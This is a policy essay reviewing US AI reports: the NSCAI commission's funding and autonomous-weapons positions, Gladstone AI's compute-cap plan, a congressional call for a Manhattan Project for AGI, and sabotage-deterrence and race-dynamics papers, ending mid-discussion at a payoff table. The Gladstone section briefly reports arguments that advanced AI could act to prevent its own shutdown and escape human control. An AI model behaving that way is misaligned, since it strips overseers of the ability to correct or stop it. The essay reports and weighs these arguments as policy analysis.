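The steep rise in civilian research money started from a small base. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a detailed plan for Congress, put government spending on AI research outside defence at about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the Defense Department was spending about $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021. At $32 billion, civilian AI research funding would approach the $41 billion that the National Institutes of Health received for medical research in 2020.

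The commissioners' main reason was that AI research had become too concentrated in a few companies. In the chapter summary, also titled *Accelerating AI Innovation*, they complain that commercial agendas were deciding the field's future and steering it towards one discipline, machine learning. They cite a finding that 131 AI professors left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Another 90 took industry jobs while staying on part-time. In 2019, 57% of new AI doctorates in North America went to industry. They argue that larger public grants, more institutes and shared computing would let other researchers compete.

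Executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle signed a warning about the dominance of large technology companies, which weakens the claim that the commissioners simply recommended spending that would benefit their employers. They still had a conflict of interest, because those four companies would be obvious suppliers for researchers who get public money for computing.

The growth rate also poses a practical problem, because civilian AI research funding would grow sixteenfold in four years, about as long as it takes to train a new researcher. If professors were already leaving, universities would have struggled to find enough good people to spend the money well in the early years.

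Oversight accounts for very little of the spending table. The $1.2 million for independent testing is less than a five-thousandth of the request for defence AI research. The commissioners also asked for $25 million for AI test facilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they listed testing, reliability and risk assessment among the priorities for the main research budget. But they didn't guarantee those priorities a share of that budget, so an agency could have followed the advice while spending nearly all its new money on making AI more capable.

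### What Congress enacted

The commissioners say in the final report's preface that Congress had already adopted "a number of" their recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. That act contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a White House office to coordinate AI research. Congress also set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource, which would provide shared computing and data for researchers. It gave the government's new AI research institutes a legal basis and authorised more AI research at several agencies.

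The commissioners welcomed this law as a set of "first moves" and built on it. They did not claim to have originated all of it, so the law is better evidence that Congress shared their thinking than that Congress followed their advice.

On 12 March 2021, Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie presented the commission's final recommendations to two House subcommittees (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). The next defence act was a clearer sign of the commission's influence. Section 247 requires the secretary of defence to report every year on the commission's recommendations, according to SparkGov's *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*. However, the Pentagon could meet that requirement by explaining each year why it had not followed a recommendation.

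One of the commission's central proposals made less progress. The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to turn scattered programmes into one strategy. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) later repeated the call, which suggests that no president had created the council. Existing offices had no reason to support a council that would have taken influence away from them. Money was evidently not the obstacle, since the commissioners estimated the cost at only $2 million a year.

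### Human judgment in the use of force

NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* covers how much control people should keep over weapons. The commissioners endorsed the Defense Department's position that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take human life, but they explained that this might require very little involvement.

The commission's reasoning depends on the difference between being accountable for an attack and supervising it. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on "a target or group of targets", a machine can carry out the remaining steps and the person is still accountable for the result. How often a person should have to step in depends on how predictable the system is, how serious the threat is and how much time there is. A weapon that spends hours in a city, where civilians come and go, may need repeated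 authorisation, while one that operates for the same time underwater or in space may need much less.

Designers would build in checkpoints where they thought them necessary and feasible. At each checkpoint, the system would stop until a person had reviewed its status and approved the next stage. The commissioners rejected a general rule that a person must approve every step. They warned that commanders under such a rule might turn to unguided weapons and kill more civilians.

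The commissioners would have allowed any of the three arrangements for the ship that defends itself against drones, if conditions justified it. They used "human judgment" to mean that someone must make a decision at some stage and be accountable for the outcome.

#### Whether accuracy would improve

The humanitarian argument rests on mistakes that people make now. The commissioners cite a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians. A system that identified targets better could save many lives. The study shows how much room for improvement there is, but not whether an AI system would do better in the same conditions.

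A critique in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, focuses on that uncertainty. The commissioners worried about system failures, untested interactions between machines and the speed of war mainly because these could escalate a conflict. The critique points out that the same factors make autonomous weapons unpredictable for civilians, and that the commissioners could have explored this danger in more depth.

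It also raises a difficulty for their account of responsibility. An autonomous weapon chooses the specific target itself, so when a commander authorises an attack on a "group of targets", what the commander has approved depends largely on how tightly the group is defined. The group could be three identified missile launchers at a known site, or every vehicle of a certain shape that enters a valley before nightfall. In the second case, the commander could be legally accountable for killing people in a vehicle that nobody had looked at.

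#### Existing rules and testing

The commissioners concluded that the Pentagon's procedures could keep American systems safe and lawful. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the armed forces use it. If engineers change how it operates, it goes through more testing. Lawyers also review every new weapon and advise commanders in the field.

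Officials have wide discretion in applying the word "appropriate". The commissioners saw this as a strength, because the right amount of supervision varies. A later administration could also change the level of supervision without changing the wording.

The commissioners also asked for better testing across the government, senior officials in charge of responsible AI at each security agency, and more research into reliability. They justified testing largely on the grounds that if systems don't work as designed, commanders won't use them and Congress won't fund them. That gives an agency a practical reason to test for failures its own staff would notice, but much less reason to test for harm to people outside the agency, who have no say in whether it keeps the system.

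A later proposal, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), would have put more pressure on the companies that build these systems. It calls for certification before the military awards a contract, with a standard document recording the tests performed, the known ways the system fails and its proper uses. ARI, an American advocacy group for AI policy, argues that unreliable and opaque systems are problems of design that the operator can't fix later. If so, the points for human review that the commissioners wanted would help only when the contractor had built a system whose status a person could understand.

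#### Surveillance

Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI for surveillance and repression "a chilling precedent", so the commissioners had to explain how American agencies would behave differently. They recommended more public information about how agencies use AI, tools for auditing those systems, and a way for people to challenge decisions that affect them. They also proposed a task force to study further changes to protect privacy and civil liberties.

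These limits are procedural. In their summary, the commissioners do not tell agencies to give up any surveillance practice, such as identifying faces in crowds. An agency could follow all of this advice and still watch many people, as long as it disclosed the programme, audited it and heard complaints.

### Nuclear weapons and the risk of escalation

The commissioners were strictest about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise a nuclear launch, and to include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's formal account of nuclear policy. AI could still help with early warning and with checking whether an apparent missile launch was a false alarm. American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the United States would have given up very little by making the pledge.

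The commission recommended that the United States then press Russia and China for the same pledge. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify it but thought it could still help. If each government is confident that the others are not building automatic launch systems, it has less reason to build one itself. An American pledge could also reduce other countries' fear of a sudden AI-enabled attack. The commissioners had some grounds for concern about both rivals, since public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make the commitment.

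On conventional war, the commission proposed talks with Russia and China about how AI might turn a crisis into a conflict. The three countries could agree on rules for autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was meant to prevent accidents and miscalculation. They could also build in "tripwires" that prevent a system from escalating a conflict without human approval.

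Some of these ideas came from people who were sceptical of the commission's wider project. Arms control experts met representatives of the commission on 24 November 2020 and urged it to support human control of nuclear decisions, automatic tripwires and talks with both rivals. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, found that the commissioners had adopted all of these recommendations in some form. The consultation seems to have changed this part of the text, or at least strengthened what was already there.

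### The argument against banning autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons at meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as those likely to harm people indiscriminately. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several dozen countries wanted an international ban, *The Nation* reported. The commissioners opposed one, and their argument went as follows:

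1. Governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. A treaty needs a definition that is clear but does not also restrict weapons the United States already has.
2. Even with a definition, nobody could check compliance. What makes a weapon autonomous is largely its software, so inspectors would need access to the code at short notice. Governments would refuse, because the code could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.
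3. Without checks, a treaty relies on good faith, and promises from Russia and China would probably be "empty ones".
4. A ban would therefore restrain mainly the countries that obey international law. If some American allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would also find it harder to fight together.
5. The costs of a ban to the United States and its allies therefore outweigh the benefits.

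#### Definitions

The problem of defining autonomous weapons is partly real. According to *Just Security*, the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross both generally accept that an autonomous weapon is one that selects and strikes its own targets, which is enough agreement to start from. But this definition also covers some weapons that navies have used for decades. ARI cites the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, as a long-established system with autonomous functions.

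Negotiators could exempt defensive systems of this kind, or ban only weapons that target people. They would then be arguing over which weapons to give up, and better definitions would not settle that argument. The commissioners objected to definitions that would "overly" constrain American capabilities, which suggests that they too were concerned with which weapons to give up.

#### Verification

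The argument depends mostly on the second step. If inspectors could detect cheating, it would matter much less whether Russia and China were sincere, because other countries would find out and could respond. Software makes cheating unusually hard to detect. A drone that needs permission to fire can look identical to one that does not, and an engineer could change one into the other after the inspectors had left.

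The commissioners thought the problem of verification might eventually be solved. They asked the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways to verify future agreements without revealing secrets. For example, weapons could keep tamper-proof records of what they had done, and inspectors could examine samples if they suspected a violation. The commissioners left open whether to regulate specific technologies once verification worked. Their table of funding requests has no separate line for verification research, which makes it look less urgent than the rest of their programme.

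The commission also applied the standard unevenly. It supported a nuclear pledge that nobody could verify, on the ground that it could still calm the other side, but treated the lack of verification as a decisive objection to a ban on autonomous weapons. One defence is that the nuclear pledge only restated American policy, so Washington would lose little if others broke it, whereas a ban would have taken useful weapons away from the countries that complied. On that reasoning, the commission's real objection was to what compliant countries would lose if others cheated. A narrower promise could pass the test it set for nuclear weapons if the United States gave up little and the promise was worth something even without inspections.

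#### Russia and China

The commissioners gave several reasons to distrust Russia and China. Neither had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles with limited autonomy into combat in Syria. China was exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously.

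None of this shows directly how either country would behave under a treaty. Exporting a weapon that no treaty bans does not break a promise. A lack of published rules may only mean that the rules are secret, as the commissioners acknowledged when they described these processes as secret "if they exist at all". The Syrian example is stronger evidence of Russian carelessness than of bad faith. It is reasonable to be suspicious of both governments, but the commissioners moved rather quickly from not knowing their procedures to expecting them to cheat.

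#### Replies from opponents, and the commission's defence

Klare, who writes on arms control, wrote that the draft report had "a distinct Cold War character" because the commissioners presented AI as the deciding factor in future wars. He contrasted their confidence in well-tested weapons with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the laws of war.

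*The Nation* went further and predicted that the programme would remake American society, turning research universities into "outposts of the Department of Defense" and moving money from medicine and climate change to military technology. The prediction about universities fits poorly with the commission's figures, since about four-fifths of its planned AI research budget is civilian. The magazine's better point is that Congress should find out whether AI will decide future battles before paying for a race on that assumption. The commissioners also wrote that much about AI's power and limits was still unknown, but they used this as a reason to act early.

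The Commission had answered the charge of militarism before its final report appeared. "The Commission is not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare," it wrote in a 2019 report quoted by Breaking Defense (2019). It argued that people nearly always use new technology to pursue power and that rivals had already made their choices, so the United States had to study military uses too. This is a persuasive case for research and defences, but a weaker one for rejecting a treaty, because a treaty is one of the few ways to change rivals' choices.

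#### What the UN talks can show

In 2019 the UN's group of government experts adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The commissioners suggested that the United States and its allies build on these principles to write shared standards for testing and using the weapons. They preferred standards to a ban because allies could adopt standards without giving up the weapons. They noted that, as of March 2021, no country with a mutual defence agreement with the United States had supported a ban.

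Slow progress at the UN is consistent with the commissioners' doubts about definitions and verification, but it does not confirm their prediction that Russia and China would make promises and break them. That prediction cannot be tested until the two countries commit to something. American opposition makes a treaty less likely, so the commission's advice could help to prevent such a test.

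## A report for the State Department that asked for limits, 2024

The National Security Commission on AI wanted American developers to go faster. Three years later, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a contractor's report for the State Department, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train AI models with more than a set amount of compute. It also proposed licences for large models and an international agency to enforce similar rules abroad.

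The contractor was Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had been warning officials about AI since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. The brothers eventually reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In October 2022, after more briefings from Gladstone, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The firm had helped convince the bureau that the problem was serious before the bureau paid for the study, which is a reason to examine the firm's evidence closely.

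The authors worked for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. Gladstone delivered the plan on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public on 11 March, as GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* records. A disclaimer on the first page says that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.

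### Weaponisation and loss of control

The report uses "weaponisation" to mean the use of AI to design or carry out a catastrophic attack, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon or a swarm of robots. It uses "loss of control" to mean that an AI system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quotes the report's reasoning that researchers expect a sufficiently advanced AI system to act to prevent itself from being turned off, because it can't accomplish its goal if it is off.

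The authors conceded that they had "no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI system will behave dangerously", and none that it would behave safely. They relied instead on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, according to Krietzberg (2024) in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*.

The Gladstone report argued that competition, mainly between companies, made both dangers worse. The first company to build AGI could expect most of the profits, so each has a strong reason to hurry and a weak one to pay for safety. The 2021 commissioners had instead described a contest with China. The difference matters for policy because the US government can regulate American companies without China's agreement. The Gladstone report also warned that countries could end up in an "AGI arms race".

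### The five lines of effort

| Line of effort | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, for the next one to three years | An observatory to monitor advanced AI; mandatory safeguards for developers; a task force to oversee them; controls on the AI supply chain |
| Preparedness | Training for officials; a system of warning signs; contingency plans |
| Research | Public money for AI safety and security research; technical standards |
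| Permanent law, after four years or more | A regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license development and deployment; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
| International rules | Safeguards in international law; an International AI Agency to verify compliance; joint supply chain controls with allies |

The executive summary gives no spending figure for any of this. Under Gladstone's licensing plan, officials would decide whether a company may build an AI system at all. The 2021 commission had not considered this kind of human oversight for AI in general, and asked instead when a person should approve a system's actions.

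The emergency powers would let the government suspend licences and, in the extreme case, stop development across the industry. Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who writes about AI policy, adds in the review *On the Gladstone Report* that companies could sue for their losses if the government could not justify the order afterwards.

The authors also wanted the government to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Edouard Harris told TIME that they had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. They favored considering a ban because users can cheaply strip the safety features from a model once they have its weights, and because a developer can't undo a release.

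### How a compute cap would work

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a law aimed at dangerous models has to identify which models those are. Training compute is convenient for this because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

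Gladstone's example had four tiers. Tier 2 began at 10^23 FLOP, and a model in it would move up a tier if it scored 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Tier 3 began at 10^24 FLOP, and Gladstone regarded a leak of the weights of a model in this tier as irreversible and a possible danger to national security. Tier 4 began at 10^25 FLOP, and training a model in it would be illegal. TIME described the cap as just above the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. But Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which would put a model already on sale over the limit.

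Mowshowitz supported the structure but objected to the thresholds. He thought 10^27 FLOP was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban. Edouard Harris replied in a comment that the thresholds were only examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat them as a proposal anyway.

The example came from a target for what the authors call the breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. They chose 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions, which would give the government time to notice a dangerous project and respond. This target is very demanding because regulators would have to keep track of quite small clusters. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review estimated that Meta could put 10^27 FLOP into a single model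 by running half of its 350,000 H100 chips for a year. On the same assumptions about each chip, about 1,350 of them could match GPT-4's estimated compute in 18 months.

To enforce the cap, the report suggested tying export licences for chips to built-in technology that reveals whether the chips are being used in a large training run. The regulator could raise the cap when developers had good evidence that the best models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

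#### How better algorithms erode the cap

Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today is far over a cap of 10^25, but in three years a developer could train an equally capable model without exceeding the cap. To keep that ability out of reach, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year and outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before.

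The report said that limiting compute could eventually become impractical as a way to stop advanced AI from spreading, and suggested that the regulator explore blocking the publication of research on more efficient algorithms. It acknowledged that this might hurt American industry and prove unfeasible. Blocking publication would also mean censoring a good deal of ordinary computer science. One of Mowshowitz's commenters pointed out that a cap on compute makes efficiency research more valuable to every company near the limit, so the cap becomes ineffective sooner.

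Lawyers have since raised the same concern about milder rules. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last, because new designs make training more efficient. A compute cap is therefore best seen as a delay of uncertain length, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

### Whether unilateral limits surrender the lead

The report orders its measures to address the objection that China would keep going while American companies waited. Export controls and other interim safeguards come first, and the government uses "the time gained" to build up a regulator. Licensing comes next, followed by an international regime.

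Suppose, as a simplified case, that American laboratories are two years ahead and Washington caps them at their present level. For two years the United States keeps a shrinking lead, and researchers can work on safety. When a Chinese laboratory catches up, Washington has to reach an agreement with China, lift the cap or let China move ahead. Export controls postpone that choice by making it harder for China to catch up. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent cap that only one country observes, but much weaker against a temporary one. The plan depends on how long the lead lasts and whether an agreement is possible when it ends.

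The authors also defended the plan more directly. In Mowshowitz's summary, they argued that most American AI work would fall outside the rules, and that some loss of speed is unavoidable if the fastest route risks catastrophe. They added that better security would help the United States compete, because foreigners could no longer steal its work.

Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that the fear of China catching up was "an illusion", because people were already stealing American work "on a routine basis". In a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces, Harris described a running joke inside one laboratory that its poor security helped America's adversaries more than their own efforts did. If China's progress comes largely from copying, slower progress in America would slow China too.

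Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Mowshowitz found it odd that no stolen model had visibly turned up. OpenAI and Anthropic later claimed that Chinese laboratories had distilled their models, which suggests that copying matters. But theft is an argument for securing laboratories, and the government could require that without limiting the size of models.

Events since 2024 have made the plan's timing harder to defend. If the gap between American and Chinese systems is closing as fast as Abiri reports, a cap would gain months rather than years. The report warned that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so reduce American influence over the supply chain. China's push to make its own chips suggests that export controls can have a similar effect.

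Mowshowitz thought the largest gap was in the report's international proposals. The report proposed a treaty and a supply chain regime run with allies, but he saw no explanation of why China would sign or what would happen if it refused. He also argued that harsh compute limits would stop the United States from getting so far ahead that China's position no longer mattered. He expected the example thresholds to drive AI development out of the United States, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

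None of this refutes the case for a short pause with a clear purpose. But the last step of the plan needed China's agreement, and the report said much more about restraining American companies than about getting that agreement.

### How people received the plan

The State Department confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the report but stressed that the views were not the government's. In June 2024 it called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" it might consult. It did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to its list of risks. A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a cap without some outside shock. American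 policy at the time used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to give the government more information, but set no upper limit on compute.

Safety advocates welcomed the report, with some reservations. The campaign group Control AI found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", which overstates how high in government the plan had reached. The LessWrong post *AI Safety Action Plan* called the report "pretty great", though its writer had only skimmed the full text. Mowshowitz already shared most of the fears in the report, but thought it gave an informed sceptic no reason to change their mind.

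In response to the proposal on open weights, Allen asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Brooks (2025) later made a broader case against such limits in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*. He is a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which releases open models, and he warned that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism". The Gladstone plan does little to address his concern about who holds power over AI, since a licensing system would favour companies that can afford to comply.

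The authors' poll of AI researchers was easy to criticise. Respondents put the chance that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, but Edouard Harris later said that the team had asked only five to ten people. The wording was also vague. In his thread, Harris described the question as the chance of ending up "on a path to" catastrophe that year, so the fact that 2024 ended without one does not show whether the respondents were wrong. The authors also published some alarming remarks from interviews with laboratory staff but, as Mowshowitz complained, no figures on how many of the 200 people interviewed shared those worries.

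David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg in an interview that he doubted AGI was close and saw "a lot of hype", but he liked the proposals for securing the supply chain. His view shows that parts of the plan don't depend on the loss-of-control argument.

Other critics attacked the authors. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked Edouard Harris to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety. Mowshowitz replied that the movement had not funded Gladstone and had no link to it. Mark Beall, the third author, left the firm and launched a political fund called Americans for AI Safety on the day the plan came out. He was clearly promoting a cause, but that doesn't show whether the cause was right.

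### Counterparts in law by late 2026

The nearest legal counterpart to the compute tiers is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category includes systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Gladstone's example would have banned training at the level where these duties apply. EU negotiators had agreed on their approach before Gladstone published, so the resemblance is not evidence that Gladstone influenced the Act.

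In the United States, Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A rule issued that month on exporting chips and model weights is also defunct. Controls on selling advanced chips to China remain, but they began in 2022 and so did not result from the plan.

Congress has not created a licensing agency or capped training compute. In June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) described Washington as still "searching for a federal approach", with a new executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and a blueprint from OpenAI appearing at about the same time. The government's own advisers had already disagreed with Gladstone about open weights. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify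 restricting them, though it wanted the government to keep that option for future models.

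## The call in Congress for a Manhattan Project for AI, 2024 to 2026

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress every year on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission listed this recommendation first among 32, MeriTalk reported. It was almost the reverse of Gladstone's plan, published eight months earlier, to cap AI training.

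### The proposed programme

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes the programme in a few lines. Congress would provide money and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The length of the contracts matters because Congress usually grants money one year at a time, and a company is unlikely to build a huge data centre for a customer that could lose its funding the following autumn.

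The secretary of defence would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for which orders suppliers must fill first. Suppose a cloud company orders 50,000 chips in January and the government places a DX-rated order for 50,000 in March. The manufacturer would have to supply the government first, even if that delayed the cloud company's chips until the summer.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained that the rating would not let the government seize private property. But he thought it could give officials priority access to every chip Nvidia sells, computing time in existing data centres, and the models themselves. He estimated that the whole effort could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

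The commissioners gave no figure, set no deadline, and chose no agency to run the programme. They also did not say who would decide whether the finished system was safe to use. Their definition of AGI was ambiguous, so officials could not be sure when the programme had succeeded.

### What the commission knew about China

The proposal appears at the front of a chapter whose main findings about AI are fairly reassuring for the United States. The commissioners wrote that China was having "mixed success" across the main parts of the competition.

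| Part of the competition | The commission's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and like-minded countries have an advantage, which China is working hard to remove |
| Compute and cloud | The United States leads in total, but China might get access to advanced computing power located abroad |
| AI models | The United States leads the world |
| Data | Each country has some advantages |

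A country can reasonably spend money to protect a lead. The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will "tip the balance of power". To justify a crash programme on that basis, they needed to show that AGI is one of these technologies and that China might get it first.

Ball found no such argument. As far as he could tell, the nearly 800-page report used the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" only in the recommendation. He suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the recommendation late as a "trial balloon", partly because its claim that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds used an odd verb for a government report. The technology chapter has "surpass" instead, so two versions of the sentence existed, which fits his theory but is far from proof of it.

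The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence in the report that "China is racing towards AGI", as one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters. Lovely also found basic mistakes, including references to a non-existent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model". He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

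The mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft, but they have no bearing on what China was doing. Lovely later went further and argued that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. That would follow if the commissioners had searched hard. But if Ball is right that the chapter never takes up the question, the lack of evidence in it gives little reason to conclude that China wasn't racing. China's own plans are better evidence, and they suggest a push for adoption and self-sufficiency.

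The chapter also includes points against a state-run programme. The commissioners credited Chinese government projects with the atomic bomb of 1964 and, later, a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. But they wrote that heavy state support had produced the inefficiencies common in centrally planned economies, and contrasted this with the more market-oriented American system. They did not explain how Washington would avoid the same waste if it directed the country's AI companies towards a single goal.

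### How the commissioners defended it

In early 2025 Axios interviewed two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver. Kuiken had put the idea to his colleagues. He argued that everyone in the field was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He said the commission had left the details of the contracts to the executive branch, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

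On the lack of evidence, Kuiken replied that Americans should always expect China to surprise them. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek had recently shown how quickly this could happen.

This is an argument for insurance, and governments do insure themselves against threats they can't confirm. But nothing China does could count against the argument, since no visible effort might only mean that the surprise is still to come. Insurance is also a bad idea if it makes the disaster more likely, and the security dilemma is a reason to fear that it would.

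When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront. His answer shows which government he trusts more, but it doesn't address the danger that neither could control the system. Schriver was not worried that the Trump administration was moving away from regulation, because he thought it would accept some rules as the technology developed. He was more concerned about complacency about China.

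Ball's questions about organisation also remained open. He asked who would lead the project, whether the government would merge the leading laboratories, and who would choose between their technical approaches. Many of the laboratories' researchers are not American citizens and might not be allowed to take part. The government would also be pooling the resources of companies it was suing for being too powerful.

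Ball also doubted that the United States would necessarily win a race run by governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build an enormous data centre in six months and fill it with chips by order of the state. Ball's doubts that larger models would be worth their cost look weaker after two more years of progress, but his point about China does not depend on them. Market competition may be an American advantage that a Manhattan Project would give up.

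### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a crash programme would provoke others to attack it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that urged the United States to out-compete China, so the paper was hard to dismiss as the work of people opposed to competition.

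Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to control superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it lost control instead, everyone would be in danger. A rival would find both outcomes intolerable.
2. A project on this scale is hard to hide, because it needs vast data centres, a great deal of electricity and many skilled people.
3. Rivals have ways to stop it. They could tamper with a training run through a cyberattack, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.
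4. A state that makes an open bid for superintelligence should therefore expect sabotage, and this expectation should deter it from trying.

They called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already broadly described relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear how they would respond to a bid for dominance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They did not ask the United States to stop competing, and they also wanted more chip production at home, wider military use of AI, and tighter control over who gets advanced chips and dangerous models.

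The nuclear comparison is the most doubtful part of the argument. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, whereas a saboteur has to act before the feared event, on a guess about what a training run will produce. A data centre training a superintelligence may look the same as one training a better office assistant. If governments disagree about which projects justify sabotage, one of them could attack a project that the other considers ordinary business.

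Better algorithms would weaken this kind of deterrence, as they would a compute cap, because a dangerous project could eventually fit into a site that spies overlook. Sabotage may also achieve little, because the researchers and their methods would survive the loss of a building. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so the government being threatened may doubt that its rival would carry one out.

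These objections do little to support the commission's proposal. Even if sabotage is unreliable, a frightened rival could still start its own crash programme. Supporters of a Manhattan Project need to show that China would neither attack the project nor copy it, and the commissioners did not discuss either response.

### Whether the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the assumptions behind the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence. They say the race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat any rival, and if governments are rational and understand this.

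Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack before that happens. Racing also leaves less time to make a powerful system controllable, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be terrible. Even if the winner keeps control, a small group of officials would hold a weapon that no court, legislature or foreign state could resist. They think liberal democracy, which the United States would be racing to defend, might not survive this.

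Katzke and Futerman would prefer the United States and China to cooperate on preventing superintelligence. They argue that a state gains little by racing alone towards something it probably can't control, whereas many people assume that each country would gain by cheating and so neither could ever trust the other. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will too.

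These invented numbers show how much depends on that claim. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

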